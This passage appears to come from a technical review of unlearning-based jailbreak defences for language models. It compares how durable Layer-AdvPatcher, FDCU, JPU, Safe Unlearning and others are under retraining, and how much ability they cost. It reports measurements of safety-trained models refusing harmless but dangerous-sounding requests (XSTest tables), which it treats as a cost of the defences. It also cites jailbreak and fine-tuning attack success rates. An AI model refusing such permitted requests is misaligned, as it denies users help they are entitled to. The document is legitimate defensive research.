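Gradient ascent lost most of its advantage over the undefended model on the two Qwen models but kept it on Llama-3, where both lost about the same number of points. FDCU was much more durable than gradient ascent, but no more durable than CIR. Removing the second filter on Qwen2.5-3B lowered the refusal rate after retraining from 88.6% to 81.2%, even though the rate before retraining was almost the same. This is the best evidence that the second filter helps.

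It is uncertain what retraining these models withstood, because Li and colleagues write in the text that they retrained on part of the forget set, but call the retraining benign in the caption of their results table. The forget set contains descriptive statements about harmful subjects, so neither version trains a model to comply with harmful requests. The retraining was also fairly mild, since it lowered the undefended models' refusal rates by only 8 to 11 points. The fine-tuning attack by Qi and colleagues, which used 100 harmful examples, was far more damaging. Another weakness is that the list of refusal phrases includes "However" and "illegal".

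Layer-AdvPatcher could be easy to undo because it uses gradient ascent, the least durable method in most of these comparisons, and edits layers near the end of the model. Li and colleagues found that FDCU lasted best in layers 24 to 28 and less well in early or final layers. A developer who plans to allow fine-tuning could check for this by training the patched model on a few hundred ordinary examples and repeating the jailbreak tests before release.

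## What does a patch cost in general ability and refused harmless requests?

Layer-AdvPatcher had little effect on general ability in tests by Ouyang and colleagues. They didn't test whether it makes a model refuse harmless requests, a common side effect of safety training. This omission matters because some models trained with other unlearning defences kept their exam scores but refused many harmless requests or could no longer write sensible answers.

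### What the usual tests measure

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Just-Eval | A judge model rates answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as helpfulness and depth | Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous |
| MMLU | The share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Damage to written answers |
| MT-Bench | A judge model rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10 | Losses confined to a few subjects |
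| XSTest | The share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that a model refuses | Nonsense answers that contain no refusal |

A typical XSTest request, cited in *CourtGuard* (2026), asks how to kill a computer process. The full test pairs such harmless requests with unsafe ones, but studies of over-refusal often use only the harmless half. A model that complied with every request would get a perfect score on that half, so the score means little unless the attack success rate (ASR) is also reported.

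Ordinary tests are a poor substitute for XSTest when measuring refusals of harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that models using two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1% of questions on average in tests of science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, the defences raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points.

### The published results for Layer-AdvPatcher

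Ouyang and colleagues used 800 Just-Eval instructions.

| Aspect | Mistral, without → with patch | Llama-2, without → with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.646 → 4.628 | 4.545 → 4.693 |
| Clarity | 4.894 → 4.848 | 4.845 → 4.846 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.709 → 4.653 | 4.567 → 4.598 |
| Depth | 4.358 → 4.408 | 4.198 → 4.398 |
| Engagement | 4.088 → 4.121 | 4.038 → 4.033 |
| Average | 4.539 → 4.532 | 4.439 → 4.514 |

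They write that the patch reduced Mistral's helpfulness by only 2%, but their own table shows a smaller loss:

$$\frac{4.646 - 4.628}{4.646} = 0.4\%$$

Even the largest drop, in factual accuracy, is only 1.2%. They may have read the difference of 0.018 points as 1.8%.

The gains on Llama-2 are more surprising. Helpfulness rose by 0.148 and depth by 0.200, both more than 2.5 times the largest standard error possible for scores between 1 and 5, so chance differences between answers are unlikely to explain them. Llama-2 is an unusually cautious model, so the patch may have made it refuse fewer ordinary requests. The judge may also have preferred longer answers. Running XSTest on the patched model would help distinguish these explanations.

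On MMLU, Mistral's score rose from 49.27% to 49.66%. Ouyang and colleagues attribute such gains to the patch reducing biases in the model's output, but the difference is too small to support this. They used a little over 7,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.495 \times 0.505}{7000}} = 0.0085$$

or 0.85 percentage points. The gain of 0.39 points is less than half of that. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) treats a similar result more cautiously. Its method raised MMLU by 0.3 points, or 0.59 standard errors, and the researchers read this as preserved ability rather than improvement.

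Both versions of Mistral answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive. The patched version gained about 27 correct answers, which would be statistically significant if fewer than about 190 answers switched between right and wrong in either direction. The score rose slightly in all nine subject groups, so there may be a small real effect, but it would have almost no practical importance.

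SafeDecoding scored only 30.33% on the same test, far below the patched model, but the low score may reflect spoiled answer formats more than lost knowledge. SafeDecoding changes the first two tokens of an answer, where a model normally gives the letter of its choice. Its Just-Eval average on Mistral was 4.567, slightly above the undefended model's, which fits this explanation.

Ouyang and colleagues report no MMLU result for Llama-2 and no Just-Eval result for whole-model unlearning. The missing Just-Eval result matters more, because the main argument for editing only a few layers is that it does less damage than editing all of them. Whole-model unlearning did not lower Mistral's MMLU score, which was 49.36% afterwards, so the patch had no loss to avoid on that benchmark.

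### Is the patch precise or just weak?

These results are only impressive if the patch also made the model safer, since a patch that changed nothing would have no side effects. On Llama-2 it brought no clear safety improvement, so its small side effects there are not evidence that it was precise. The same applies to whole-model unlearning on Mistral, where it barely changed the average harmfulness score.

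The evidence that the patch is precise is stronger for Mistral. Its harmfulness score fell by between 0.41 and 0.77 points on four of the five tests, while its Just-Eval average fell by 0.007, so the patch evidently affected answers to harmful requests much more than answers to ordinary ones. However, ordinary instructions are very different from the text the patch was trained to suppress, so even a fairly imprecise edit could leave the Just-Eval average almost unchanged. Harmless questions about the same subjects as the harmful requests would be a harder test of precision.

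Researchers could learn more by training the patch and whole-model unlearning to the same harmfulness score, then measuring how much general ability each model lost and how many harmless requests it refused. A stronger patch might well have larger side effects. LED, which blocked far more attacks in its own tests, lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score by 0.18 points.

### Why multiple-choice scores can hide damage

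The Gradient Difference version of the patch gives some reason to distrust MMLU. The patched Mistral's very high ASR on plain AdvBench requests suggests that the edit damaged the model, yet Ouyang and colleagues report an MMLU score of 49.38% for it, again slightly above the undefended model's.

In a clearer example, Zhang and colleagues trained models with Safe Unlearning but left out the term that preserves helpful answers to harmless questions.

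| Model | Training | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | Full method | 6.78 | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | Without the preserving term | 3.23 | 66.3% |
| Mistral | Full method | 5.55 | 58.9% |
| Mistral | Without the preserving term | 4.13 | 58.4% |

Llama-3.1 lost more than half of its MT-Bench score but only about one point on MMLU, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have thought the model was almost undamaged.

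A model can pick the right option on a multiple-choice test without being able to write a coherent sentence. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Methods related to gradient ascent, including NPO, reduced performance much more on tests that require written answers than on multiple-choice tests. After NPO, the model gave all four answer letters similarly low scores on a biosecurity question, and the tokens with the highest scores formed meaningless text.

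MMLU scores did reflect some damage in that study. They were 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU, the method that replaces internal vectors for harmful text. A large drop in MMLU is therefore a useful warning, but a stable score is weak evidence that a model still works.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Zhang and colleagues also measured over-refusal. Their comparison included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer. The strong setting below widens the gap between the probabilities of these two responses.

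| Defence | Mistral, MMLU | Mistral, XSTest refusals | Llama-3.1, MMLU | Llama-3.1, XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 2.8% | 67.8% | 4.0% |
| Refusal training | 59.4% | 5.6% | 67.7% | 4.4% |
| DPO, mild | 58.9% | 17.6% | 68.0% | 8.8% |
| DPO, strong | 59.0% | 24.4% | 67.6% | 35.6% |
| RMU | 58.1% | 2.0% | 66.6% | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 59.7% | 10.0% | 68.1% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 58.9% | 7.2% | 67.4% | 29.6% |

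Safe Unlearning raised the number of harmless requests that Llama-3.1 refused from 10 to 74 out of 250, but hardly changed its MMLU score. Mistral's refusals rose from 7 to 18, a larger increase than chance would usually produce.

The two DPO settings suggest that stronger protection tends to bring more refusals. On Llama-3.1, the strong setting cut PAIR's success rate on unseen requests from 48% to 14%, but quadrupled the XSTest refusal rate. The trade-off varies by method, though. Circuit Breaker held PAIR to 7% on Llama-3.1 with an XSTest refusal rate of only 5.2%. Because Circuit Breaker often answers harmful requests with nonsense, its XSTest answers should also be checked for nonsense, which might not count as refusal. Zhang and colleagues point out that including dangerous-sounding harmless requests in the training data can greatly reduce refusals of harmless requests.

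Wang and colleagues report that JPU reduced over-refusal, with the XSTest refusal rate falling from 28.80% to 22.40% on Llama-2 and from 3.20% to 1.60% on Llama-3. They take this as evidence that JPU separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The evidence is limited because the Llama-3 result is a change from eight refusals to four, and the Llama-2 change is only about 1.6 standard errors. JPU also trains the whole model on ordinary text, which could make it more willing to answer in general. Training the original model on that text alone would show how much of the change comes from JPU's handling of jailbreaks. Still, there is no sign that JPU increased refusals of harmless requests, and it lowered MT-Bench scores only from 6.31 to 6.24 on Llama-2 and from 8.10 to 7.98 on Llama-3.

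JPU's advantage over other defences on XSTest is harder to judge. The rates for JPU and the original models correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 250, but nine of the ten rates for the other defences don't. For example, 27.78% of 250 is 69.45. Wang and colleagues may have used a different number of requests for those defences or averaged several runs.

Wang and colleagues found an XSTest refusal rate of 5.44% for Safe Unlearning on Llama-3, far below the 29.6% its developers found on Llama-3.1. Wang and colleagues' version also barely lowered the success rate of MIX-JAIL attacks on Llama-3. Both results would make sense if their training had changed the model less than the developers' did, although the models and tests also differed.

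It is unclear whether Layer-AdvPatcher makes a model refuse more or fewer harmless requests. Random token dropping may have put some acceptable requests into the forget set, which could make the model less likely to help with similar ones. But patched Mistral seems to use fewer refusal phrases than before, so it might respond to harmless requests that sound dangerous with irrelevant text instead of refusing. An XSTest run would need a judge that checks whether each answer is useful, because a count of refusals would miss irrelevant answers.

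### Harmless knowledge close to the forgotten text

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Safe Unlearning also removes harmless knowledge by asking 100 harmless questions related to the harmful answers in their training data, such as a question about legal uses of a VPN. After unlearning, Llama-3.1 gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. The high refusal rate on XSTest is therefore probably due more to alarming words in the requests than to lost knowledge of the subjects.

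Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found much more damage when they tested Yao and colleagues' method, which Layer-AdvPatcher builds on. They trained an earlier version of Mistral-7B-Instruct until it gave no harmful answers to 50 requests. They then wrote 161 harmless questions using keywords from the harmful examples.

| Measure | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
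|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| MT-Bench | 6.70 | 5.08 |
| Average score on related harmless questions (1–10) | 7.26 | 3.45 |
| Related answers with the lowest score | 0% | 38.5% |

Ko and colleagues trained another model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model couldn't answer. In the final set, 89.4% of the questions received the lowest score, which usually meant an incomplete or meaningless answer. Since they kept only questions that had already caused failures during the search, this figure shows that many such failures exist but doesn't measure how often users would encounter them.

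The two groups probably got different results because they chose different text to preserve. Zhang and colleagues trained on written refusals and 1,000 ordinary conversations, whereas Ko and colleagues preserved 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA. Layer-AdvPatcher uses the same loss that did badly in Ko and colleagues' study but changes far fewer weights, so its side effects could be much smaller. The 161 questions would be a good test of that.

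Repairing the damage afterwards is difficult without bringing back harmful answers. When Ko and colleagues trained the unlearned model on the questions it had failed, its average score on the related questions rose to 7.49, but 10% of its answers to the harmful requests were harmful again. When they used a KL term for the repair instead, 90% were harmful.

Averages can also hide losses in one field. *PreUnlearn* (2026) argues that evaluations should separate damage in the field targeted for unlearning from damage in distant fields, which a single score for general ability can't do. In an example from science, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (*SoSBENCH*, 2025) used 3,000 harmful requests from six scientific fields to test two models after RMU had removed hazardous scientific knowledge.

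| Model | Harmful answers in biology | Harmful answers in all six fields | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 93.0% → 87.0% | 90.3% → 89.6% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.2% → 57.2% | 80.6% → 77.5% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning reduces risk but may harm performance on tasks that depend on science. The safety gain was almost entirely in biology, so unlearning one field did little for the others. Their evidence for the harm is weaker. MMLU also covers subjects such as law and history, and if they used all 14,042 questions, each drop is about two standard errors or slightly less. But one percentage point is about 140 questions, and if most of those were in biology, the loss would be serious for a biologist. Scores for each subject would show whether the losses were concentrated there.
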